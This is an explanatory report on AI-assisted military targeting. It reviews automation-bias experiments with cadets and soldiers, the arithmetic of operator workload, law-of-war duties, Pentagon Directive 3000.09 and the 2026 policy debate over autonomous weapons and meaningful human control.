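The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The 3.9% and 9.0% figures are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The adjusted estimates are about twice as high because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. They also account for differences in practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

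The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. That should be about half the rounds with AI advice, because the advice was right or wrong at random. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and should have received advice in about 520 of them, yet the results count 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer. If the study counted these as rejections of correct advice, the true rate of aversion is much lower than 44%. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

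The result on wrong advice is more convincing, but it doesn't show that West Point's teaching protects cadets. The public group scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores. But in the same analysis, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which weakens the case that this knowledge made the difference. Selection for the academy, general military training or motivation could also explain the gap. The public survey took place three years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar, although Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little in a task about aircraft shapes.

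The experiment also made bad advice easier to resist than it would be in many command posts, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation. A soldier using Maven Smart System sees a yellow box around an object from the start and may never form an independent opinion. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always knew which aircraft they had to identify.

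### A little knowledge of AI

The full nine-country experiment used the same task and had about 9,000 participants, roughly 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI, a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience, and compared the score with how often people changed their answer on an AI's advice.

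People with the least background had a 20% chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to recognise its limits.

The curve measures reliance on AI rather than error, because the advice was right about half the time and switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Its fall at the upper end rests on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86. The experiment compared different people at one moment, so it cannot show that taking a short course on AI will make a soldier more gullible.

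People's confidence in their own ability also affected how they used AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong later changed their decisions on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Among the less capable group, those with a stronger background in AI used the advice better. When they changed a decision, about 50% of those with the least background were correcting a mistake, compared with nearly 70% of those with the most.

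### Soldiers who preferred human advice

Research with Israeli military personnel found too little trust in AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of an AI targeting tool and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI tool. The difference was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

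This is the largest of these experiments with military participants, but Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. It measured whether participants were willing to approve a strike, not whether their decisions were correct. Reluctance to kill civilians on a machine's recommendation is an error only if the recommendation was sound. People who know researchers are watching may also take more care than they would on the 50th target of a night shift.

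In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested a task closer to a gunner's in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026). Officer cadets watched video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. The clips carried a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. Labels had no significant effect on the 54 cadets who saw clear footage. The researchers suspected that these cadets could see too well to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27, but again found no significant effect.

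The second group was too small to rule out a large effect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision about a man with a rifle was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. Even this difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant.

The Australian cadets also made many mistakes when they had no help from AI. When the man in military clothing carried an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle, their estimated chance of deciding correctly in clear footage fell from 94% to 32%. A correct label from the AI made almost no difference, which suggests that accurate recommendations do little to help people who are confident in what they think they see.

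These experiments don't settle how an air-defence crew would behave. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. Reassuring results don't always apply to other types either. The participants judged aircraft, strikes or people one at a time and already knew where to look, whereas a counter-drone operator may have 20 tracks on a screen, several of them birds, and no indication of which one deserves attention.

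### Catching up with the battle

Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Operators build this knowledge as they do the work themselves, but those who only watch automation can lose it without noticing, because the screen keeps updating correctly whether or not they are following it.

To judge a drone track, an operator needs to know where it came from, which friendly aircraft are nearby, which sensors support it and how the rest of the attack is developing. An operator who has lost that knowledge needs time to recover it. The aircraft experiments did not measure this delay, because each round began with the participant already looking at the aircraft.

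The effect on a defence can still be large. In the earlier hypothetical attack by 20 drones, an operator had 60 seconds to approve engagements and needed five seconds for each, which allowed 12 approvals. If the operator had stopped following the battle and needed 40 seconds to catch up, the remaining 20 seconds would allow only four. An operator who didn't catch up first could still approve 12, but would rely almost entirely on the software's labels.

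A display can shorten the delay by showing each track's recent path and marking what has changed since the operator last looked at it. Having operators handle some tracks manually during quiet periods might keep them involved, but it would bring back some of the workload the automation was meant to remove.

### Ten wrong recommendations in a hundred

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors lets 3 through, while a rushed reviewer who catches only 30% lets 7 through. Reviewers also reject some of the 90 good recommendations, and the number they reject depends on how much they trust the machine.

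The table compares three hypothetical reviewers with no review. The unhurried reviewer rejects 9 good recommendations, and the rushed reviewer who trusts the software rejects 3. The rushed reviewer who distrusts the software catches 70% of the errors by rejecting many recommendations, including 36 good ones. The last two columns give weighted totals of the mistakes, with each wrong rejection counting as 1.

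| Reviewer | Wrong ones approved | Good ones rejected | Cost if a wrong approval counts as 10 | Cost if a wrong approval counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Unhurried | 3 | 9 | 39 | 12 |
| Rushed, trusting | 7 | 3 | 73 | 10 |
| Rushed, distrustful | 3 | 36 | 66 | 39 |

If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed opportunity, as might be true of a planned strike in a town, the unhurried reviewer is clearly the best choice and even the distrustful one is better than nobody. If the two mistakes are equally bad, careful review does slightly more harm than good, because it catches 7 errors but rejects 9 good recommendations. This could apply to a missile attack in which every rejected engagement lets a real missile through.

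The cadets' 8.3% counts those who changed their answer to a wrong one. It seems to leave out those who were wrong from the start and whose mistake the AI confirmed, so it would be wrong to use it in this table as the share of errors that would get past them.

### Helping people judge better

Telling people how reliable a recommendation is changes their behaviour. The West Point cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The matched public group barely reacted. In the full nine-country sample, the description had the most effect on people who already had above-average trust in AI.

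But advice described as "extensively tested" was wrong as often as the other advice in these experiments, so the description influenced the cadets' decisions without making them more accurate. A confidence score on a targeting screen could have the same effect if nobody has checked it against real outcomes.

Explanations have a similar weakness. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made participants as willing to act on the AI's information as on a human officer's, which helps if the system is right but is dangerous if it is wrong. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They favour designs that make users engage critically with the output and verify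 it independently. On a targeting screen, the original image and the date of each report would probably do this better than a paragraph explaining the software's confidence.

A soldier can make an independent check by recording an answer before seeing the machine's. The aircraft experiments used this procedure, but they had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how many errors it prevents. The procedure takes time, and it is impossible if the software is used to find the object in the first place.

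Another option is to add a second reviewer, with either person able to veto a recommendation. If each independently catches 70% of errors, about 1 of the 10 wrong recommendations would get through instead of 3. If each wrongly rejects 10% of the good recommendations, they would reject 17 of them instead of 9. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved. If this lowers the second reviewer's catch rate to 30%, about 2 wrong recommendations would get through.

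Planted errors would give reviewers a reason to keep checking. Airport security software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of harmless bags for the same reason. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which reports that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. This supports the reasoning behind planted errors, but it is not a test of them in a targeting cell.

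Planting errors would also measure how often reviewers catch them. If a team caught 35 out of 50, its true catch rate would probably be between about 56% and 81%. The Army would have to make sure a planted target could never reach a launcher, and it would probably have to suspend the tests during an attack.

The case for training is plausible but indirect. Horowitz, who co-wrote the West Point study, told Defense One (2026) that its results suggest training against automation bias "could be effective", but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Practice with failures, which Hawley recommends for Patriot crews, would expose soldiers to the machine's mistakes before those mistakes matter. It could also push them towards algorithm aversion if they learn that the machine fails but not under which conditions.

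Training individual soldiers won't help much if their orders contradict it. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior leaders rather than the operator's psychology.

There is little direct evidence on how many decisions one person can handle. In the nine-country experiment, people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with poorer images, so the effect of time alone cannot be isolated. Each participant also made only ten decisions, so the experiment did not test how people judge recommendations after a hundred.

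A limit on how many recommendations each operator reviews would also require a rule for handling the excess. If an operator can properly check 60 an hour and 90 arrive, the other 30 have to wait, be passed to someone else or be acted on without a proper check. Waiting is rarely an option in air defence, so a limit works there only if there are enough operators to share the work during an attack.

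## What law and Pentagon policy require of the human decision

Neither the law of war nor Pentagon policy sets a minimum time for a person to check a target. The law requires commanders to meet their duties as far as is "feasible" in the circumstances. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Words such as these leave a lot of room for argument about whether a quick approval is enough.

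### Four duties in a fire mission

The Pentagon's official guide to this law is the Department of Defense Law of War Manual. In her Lieber Institute article on counterfire, Capt. Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, picks out four of the manual's rules on attacks.

Under the rule of distinction, combatants may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An enemy rocket launcher is always a military objective, but a fire order targets a coordinate, and the launcher may have left by the time the rocket lands.

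The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. Suppose a launcher is parked beside a clinic. Destroying the launcher brings a large advantage if it is firing at a crowded base, and a much smaller one if it has broken down. An attack expected to cause the same harm to the clinic could therefore be lawful in the first case and unlawful in the second.

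Combatants must also take feasible precautions. The Manual's examples include checking how reliable the information about a target is, comparing the target's location with lists of protected sites, reviewing previously approved targets, and observing the target by drone.

Finally, combatants must assess the available information in good faith. This rule protects a commander whose reasonable decision later turned out to be wrong, but not one who ignored a report that was easy to open.

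The time available affects what is feasible. A battery under fire may lawfully act on less information than a staff that has spent days planning to attack a depot. In both cases the legal duties fall on people, not on any software they use to help meet those duties.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may still find and track possible targets, point them out, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if its design lets an operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable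 levels of damage occur".

These categories roughly match a human in the loop and a human on the loop. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The main text of the 2023 version doesn't contain that phrase either. Officials who promise a human in the loop are therefore describing a practice or an intention that goes further than the directive.

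The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a gap that Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic criticised. Other provisions give the phrase some meaning. Screens must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The armed forces must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment.

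But the directive's central requirement is about design. Even if a counter-drone system has an excellent screen and a reliable stop button, a commander could still give its operator too many tracks to follow. The directive addresses this only by requiring the people who use a weapon to do so "with appropriate care".

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before units receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

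Some weapons are exempt from this review. The exemption that matters most for air defence covers operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed platforms by intercepting "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may select only materiel targets (equipment, not people), and they still need testing and a legal review.

### Orders and doctrine from 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordering yearly reviews of it. The 2023 version was still in force at that point, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 rules may since have changed.

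Trump's memorandum gives only a rough idea of what a new version would contain. AI systems must "respect the chain of command", and people must be able to monitor and correct them. The text doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, so the update could keep that phrase, reword it or drop it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption, although it also calls for rigorous testing.

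The Pentagon had already revised its joint targeting doctrine, which staffs in all the services use to choose targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says officials approved the unpublished text in April. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person starts an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. The chapter also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions, but the document doesn't provide them.

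This forecast, in a doctrine document, doesn't exempt any weapon from the directive, but it shows that military planners regard a human in the loop as the current arrangement rather than a permanent one. A Pentagon official replied that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Patriot's automatic mode is consistent with that statement only if the official didn't count Patriot's software as AI, or didn't count its engagements as critical operational decisions.

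On 28 September, Hegseth ordered faster approvals for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete a weapon's legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials can issue interim approvals if tests point to low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to JIATF-401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. The article mentions no such requirement for approvals, so an official who is unsure may find it easier to approve a request than to reject it.

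The memo speeds up the arrival of weapons, but it changes no existing policy on their operational use, according to a Pentagon release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

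Project teams don't always seem to follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials about 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's six "responsible AI" tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

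The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But Directive 3000.09 separately requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be monitored for changes that call for new tests. If any of the three projects was such a weapon, its managers would need a better answer before fielding it. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

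### Three systems under the 2023 directive

The problem, Noah Tan writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), is that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The table applies the 2023 text to three systems of the kinds the Army uses or plans to use.

| System | Likely category | Senior review? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven nominates a launcher and a person approves it | Not a weapon, or part of a semi-autonomous one | No | How much a person must do to "select" a target |
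| Software fires at drones over a base while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | No, if it meets the conditions for local defence | What counts as a time-critical attack |
| A missile picks a ship or vehicle after launch | Semi-autonomous if an operator selected a specific group, otherwise autonomous | Only if autonomous | How likely it must be that no other object is in the search area |

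### A launcher on Maven's list

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, applies only to weapons. It can therefore leave out an important targeting tool such as Maven Smart System, which cannot fire anything. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of the policy and later a co-author of the West Point study, told reporters in 2023 that autonomous weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", according to Breaking Defense.

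The answer is less certain if Maven passes targets directly to fire-direction software and a launcher. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system to include the equipment a weapon needs to work, so the whole chain might count as one weapon system. It would still be semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects each target, because the definition of semi-autonomous expressly allows software to point out potential targets.

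The text's weak point is the word "select", which requires no minimum knowledge or effort. If Maven proposes a launcher and an officer accepts it after three seconds, the officer has arguably selected it. If the unit instead set the software to send every nomination scoring above 0.95 straight to a battery, nobody would have selected the target, and the chain would need senior review.

Approving several targets at once falls between those two. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks, so an officer could probably approve such a formation with one click. Five launchers scattered across a province would be much harder to describe as one group.

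The law of war applies to the strike whatever the category, so the officer who approves the strike must meet the four duties even if the directive does not cover the software.

### Drones over a base

Counter-drone software that can choose a drone and fire unless an operator stops it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The hypothetical attack by 20 drones arriving in 100 seconds fits the local-defence exemption well because the targets are unmanned, the defenders are protecting a base with people in it, and the attack is urgent and large.

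A small drone flying at 10 metres a second is a harder case. If a radar detects it 5 kilometres away, the crew has more than eight minutes before it arrives, so the attack may not be time-critical. A reconnaissance drone circling for an hour might not be attacking at all. The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and commanders need specific approval to use it in any other way. Commanders would therefore need rules on when to switch on the automatic mode, as well as on what it may shoot.

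The operator also needs a realistic chance to intervene. If the software launches 12 interceptors at once, each 20 seconds from its target, an operator who needs five seconds to check a track can check only four before the interceptors arrive. Even those checks are useful only if the interceptors accept an order to abort. Losing one friendly surveillance drone this way might be acceptable, but losing a crewed helicopter would not be.

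A separate exemption covers autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. These don't need senior review, even if no operator supervises them. A base could therefore have an unsupervised jammer and a supervised gun, and neither would need review by the three senior officials.

Neither exemption covers an automatic strike on the drones' launch site, which Williams's description of IBCS does not rule out. Destroying a launcher 100 kilometres away may prevent the next attack, but it does not intercept the current one. If software selected the launcher and fired on it without an operator's decision, the weapon would need senior review.

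### A missile that picks its own ship

Under the directive, missiles that find their target after launch are semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy ships, and let the missile hit any ship in it.

The operator may not select a type of target, because the directive states that a particular model of tank or aircraft is not a specific target group. If a crew sent a Precision Strike Missile with a seeker to search a strait for any destroyer of a certain class, the missile would be an autonomous weapon. It would need senior review because attacking ships is not local defence.

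"Maximize the probability" doesn't set a minimum probability. Suppose an operator selects a flotilla, and the seeker's search area contains an average of 0.2 other ships. If those ships are scattered at random, there is an 18% chance that at least one is inside the area. Halving the area would cut the chance to about 10%, but the flotilla would be more likely to have sailed out of it, and the directive doesn't specify which option is better.

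Pentagon policy requires the missile to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Without a data link it can only break off, for example by crashing into empty sea. If the Army changed the software of a missile approved for use against ships so that it could seek vehicles on land, the missile would probably need a new review, because both its targets and its surroundings would be substantially different.

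### Better tools, higher expectations

Ezekannagha assumes that Maven Smart System, TITAN and the airspace tool ASTARTE are lawful in themselves and asks how a commander can use them lawfully. She argues that these systems raise the standard of good faith because they change the available information.

Suppose a counterfire radar locates a launcher and a 20-minute-old satellite image shows a clinic beside that point. In the past, the image might have been held at a distant headquarters and not reached the battery commander in time. If TITAN displays it next to the radar report, the commander has to take it into account. Ezekannagha concludes that commanders who use such tools must learn how they work, and asks whether failing to understand or use them could itself breach the rule. She doesn't say that commanders must accept every recommendation or that armies must buy any particular technology.

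If checking the reliability of information is a precaution, commanders need to know how often a tool is wrong in conditions like theirs. The Army has published no such figures for Maven or TITAN, so an officer who has not seen internal test results and knows only that the tool is fast cannot weigh its recommendations properly.

Ezekannagha wants operators to be able to edit the fire commands that software produces. If they can't modify or override a command, she argues, the system is in effect deciding on distinction or proportionality, even though a person formally authorises the shot. Suppose the software proposes six rockets against the launcher near the clinic, and the fire direction officer thinks one would be enough. An officer who can only accept or reject the command must choose between too much force and no attack, but one who can edit it can fire a single rocket. To do so, the officer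 has to be able to work out the effect of one rocket without the software, so Ezekannagha also calls for continued technical training.

She proposes five standing procedures for units.

| Procedure | Example of a mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Routinely check databases, communication links and the commander's guidance | A strike on a building that the enemy army left two years ago |
| Name people at each level who are responsible for the system and its updates | An outdated list that each staff section thought another was maintaining |
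| Train individuals in how the system handles distinction and proportionality | An operator who assumes the software has already weighed the civilian harm |
| Specify who may change weapon choices, civilian-harm settings, no-strike lists and limits from the rules of engagement | A sergeant who removes a protected site to clear a blocked mission |
| Repeat team training and certification, with realistic scenarios | A crew that knows the buttons but has never had to reject a plausible target |

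These measures are sensible and fairly cheap, and most would help with older software too. They mainly improve the system's inputs and the crew's skills before a mission. None guarantees the crew enough time to examine a particular target.

### Is a person at the fire button enough?

Ezekannagha writes that the three tools, as currently designed, raise no human-in-the-loop concerns because none of them "pushes the fire button". This is a sound reading of Directive 3000.09. A tool that only recommends doesn't select and engage targets by itself, so it isn't an autonomous weapon.

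It is a weaker answer to whether a person really decides. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado itself decided to fire, but its control of the launch did not correct the computer's mistake.

In fires, a lack of time can make a person's approval just as ineffective. Suppose an officer receives 300 recommendations in an hour and needs 40 seconds to open and examine the image for each one. The officer could check only 90 in that hour. All 300 decisions would have a human in the loop, but the officer would have to approve or reject the other 210 without looking at the image, and automation bias makes approval more likely.

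Her requirement for editable commands ensures that an officer who spots a mistake can act on it, but an officer with 12 seconds probably won't spot one. A fuller test would also assess whether the person had the time and evidence to find out that the recommendation was wrong.

Ezekannagha could reply that the law allows reduced precautions when time is short, if people act in good faith. That reply is strong if the enemy causes the shortage of time, for instance by shelling a base, but much less convincing if the Army causes it by setting a quota of 1,000 decisions an hour or cutting the crew. A headquarters that could have assigned a second officer, or left a fixed target until the next day, will struggle to argue that a proper check was not feasible.

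### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

Ezekannagha writes that accountability "can only rest with humans", and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI likewise make its personnel responsible for how they use AI. The presidential memorandum's accountability clause covers free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken strikes.

The commander has the main responsibility. Under the Manual, as Ezekannagha describes it, subordinates may make decisions on a commander's behalf unless ordered otherwise, but commanders should not leave those decisions to whoever is running the software. Commanders can be criminally liable for war crimes they ordered, or should have known about and failed to prevent. Most mistaken strikes don't create this liability, because an honest and reasonable error is generally not a war crime.

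An operator who approves a strike must also act with care. The military could prosecute a soldier for dereliction of duty for ignoring a clear on-screen warning, even if the strike was not a war crime. It would be harder to blame a soldier who followed procedures and had ten seconds to decide. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures, which raises the question of whether the people who wrote those procedures and set the computer's threat criteria were at fault.

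A strike can therefore be wrong without any one person being clearly at fault. Ezekannagha warns that a unit that neglects its databases and settings can systematically fail to comply with the law, even if each commander acts in good faith. The named people and traceable approvals she demands would help investigators find where the failure began. Her demand would have been hard to meet with the first NGC2 prototype, which kept no log of what its users did.

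Developers are unlikely to be held liable in US courts for deaths in combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the US government and companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case against all of them because the deaths arose from combat. US law also often protects contractors whose equipment follows specifications the government approved, provided they warned it of dangers they knew about. The Pentagon can still cancel a supplier's contract or demand repairs, but neither measure compensates victims.

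Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of who wrote the software they use, but a case can end without a judgment or an admission of liability. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The United States settled the case in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

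## The dispute over how much control humans should keep

All sides say that humans should stay in charge of lethal force, but they disagree about how much the human has to know and do. Army leaders describe AI as an adviser. Neil Thurgood told the symposium that Lacdan covered that AI "is not designed to replace the commander". Heininger gives the Army's overarching goal for AI in command as "human decisions at machine speed". That goal is harder to meet, because software can rank far more targets in a minute than a person can examine.

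Other officials want to leave room for machines to decide. Gen. Dagvin Anderson, who heads US Africa Command, told CBS News that he found the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish", but added that "it's also foolish not to adopt it because our adversaries will".

Critics want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, calls for one that bans some of these weapons and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty, and warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck". Some scholars, however, think well-used machines could spare civilians.

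Better data could end some of these arguments, but not all of them.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Does software mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets more often than a crew does? | Tests that count the errors of both in the same conditions |
| Law | Do existing rules already cover autonomous weapons well enough? | A treaty, a statute or a court ruling |
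| Values | May a machine choose to kill a person if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier? | Only a political choice |

### The push for autonomous weapons in autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star general or admiral would lead. He said military processes were not keeping up with changes in warfare, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that the command's responsibilities would include drones, AI and command-and-control systems, so it could cover targeting software as well as weapons. The target date for the command is 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*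 that each service will also set up a component command.

A memo dated the next day, 1 October, orders the creation of the US Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed the memo, which also tells the Army's acquisition chief to put one office in charge of buying its priority autonomous systems, Military Times reports. Two weeks later, Hegseth told the annual meeting of the Association of the US Army that the Pentagon was asking Congress for roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. The Pentagon wants to increase its stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions.

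A stock of that size would strain human control even if operators had plenty of time for every decision. If 50,000 drones were flying at once and one soldier could direct five, the Army would need 10,000 operators. If it had only 1,000, each would have to direct 50 drones, and the Army would probably let the drones make more of the decisions. The announcements so far concern organisation and money. Directive 3000.09, or whatever replaces it, still sets the rules on who may approve an engagement.

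### Does speed force delegation?

The case for delegation is strongest in defence against massed drones. In the earlier example, one operator could approve only 12 of the 20 engagements in time, so requiring separate approval for each would let eight drones through. Opponents can reply that the Army should buy longer-range sensors or add operators. But an attacker can add drones more cheaply than the defender can add trained people. Against 100 drones, the same base would need nine operators, all following the battle from the start.

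That reasoning doesn't apply to every weapon. At the African Lion exercise in Morocco, Overland AI showed ULTRA, a robotic vehicle that drives itself and can carry a machine gun, mines and explosive charges. For now, a person fires the gun remotely. Tim Bishop, the company's director of business development, told CBS News that it would be technically possible to let the machine decide when to open fire.

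1st Lt. Vincent Gasparri, who leads an innovation team in the 173rd Airborne Brigade, estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one exercise. The soldiers were practising breaching, or opening a path through enemy obstacles, and he said robots would "undoubtedly" save lives in this work. He is probably right, but a remotely operated gun also keeps soldiers out of danger. An army also usually chooses when to begin a breach, so split-second reactions matter less than in defending against a drone attack.

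Jamming is a better reason to automate the gun, because a remote gunner cannot fire it without a radio link. The Army would have to choose between a robot that stops shooting when it loses contact and one that keeps firing on its own. If the robot stops, the soldiers behind it may be left without covering fire. If it continues, nobody can tell it that the enemy has surrendered.

### Targeting objects and targeting people

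A UN and Red Cross proposal would ban both autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the second ban to be broader, covering weapons that target people "by design or in practice", according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

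The law of war protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, which is one reason to treat people differently from objects. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that machines cannot understand "the contextual signals" as a human does. A gun that fires only at drones does not need to detect surrender, because drones cannot surrender, but a weapon aimed at objects can still kill people.

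| Automatic weapon | Does it deliberately target people? | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that fires at drones over a desert base | No | The crew of a misidentified aircraft |
| The same gun beside a town | No | Residents, from stray rounds or debris |
| Missile that picks out rocket launchers | Arguably, because launchers have crews | The crew and anyone nearby |
| Robot machine gun that fires at soldiers | Yes | Wounded or surrendering soldiers, and civilians it mistakes for soldiers |

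The missile is the difficult case for long-range fires. Its designers could say that it targets equipment, which is what current Pentagon rules on local defence require automatic interceptors to do. Under Türk's wording, a government would have to consider that destroying an occupied launcher nearly always kills its crew.

Another difficulty is predictability. The Red Cross contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nobody can predict every output of an image-recognition model, so a strict ban on unpredictable weapons might cover any that use such a model to choose targets. A looser rule could require known error rates, much as gunners know how widely their shells scatter. Governments would then have to measure how often a weapon picks the wrong target in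 conditions like those in which they plan to use it.

### When approval is only a formality

Critics of nominal approval have the better argument where staff have too little time to review the recommendations. An anonymous officer in Morocco told CBS News that "we can never delegate the responsibility of the decisions over to a computer." He has a strong legal case, but an officer who approves 100 recommendations without opening the images has left the judgement to the computer, even though the officer is still responsible for the decisions.

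A treaty on autonomous weapons might not change this. The Red Cross defines them as weapons that select and apply force to targets "without human intervention", which excludes a system whose targets an officer approves, even if the officer presses "accept" after three seconds. ThePrint reports that the draft text under discussion in Geneva calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control". "Control" goes further than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and could require that a person be able to change the outcome. But the draft applies this requirement to systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would probably not cover Maven Smart System.

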